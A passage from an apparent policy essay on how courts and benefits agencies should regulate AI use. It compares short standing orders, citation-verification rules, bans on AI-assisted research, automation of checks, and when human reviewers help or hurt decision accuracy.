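Broad standards avoid several of these problems. One judge's standing order, posted on the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, simply requires anyone using AI to comply with Rule 11(b), the equivalent rule for exchanging evidence, and any other relevant rule. The order adds almost no burden and won't go out of date when the technology changes. Florida's new rule on citations is nearly as short, and it expressly lets courts punish a breach, according to LawNext's *Florida Supreme Court Tackles AI Hallucinations With New Rule* (2026).

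Short rules work in court because the opposing party will look for breaches. A benefits claimant usually has neither a lawyer nor access to the agency's records, and so would find it very hard to enforce a broad duty of "effective" review. Detailed rules are most useful where nobody outside the organisation is likely to notice a failure. Even there, legislators can state the duty broadly and specify in detail only the evidence that the organisation must produce.

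Sometimes a rule should forbid using AI for a step instead of adding a reviewer. The federal court for western North Carolina requires filers to certify that they used no AI for research, except AI built into traditional legal research tools, and that a lawyer or paralegal checked every citation (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2026). The exception is generous, because commercial research products often hallucinated when Magesh and colleagues tested them. The ban is also hard to obey for someone like Quesada, who apparently didn't know he had used AI. A ban works better when software can enforce it. For example, an agency can remove its system's permission to issue refusals, and an inspector can confirm this in minutes.

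Other steps are better automated. A computer can match an approved file with the released one more reliably than a tired official, and the same is nearly true of checking whether a case exists, wherever a complete database is available. Green would also let algorithms make most or all of a decision when they are trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could worsen the results. For example, removing the reviewer who turned 100 errors into 112 would improve the average decision, though in the EU the agency would still have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

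When a decision needs a lot of discretion, the agency should have people make it without the system if the system is unreliable and reviewers can't catch enough of its errors in a realistic trial. Adding a second reviewer would help little if both lack the information needed to spot the errors.
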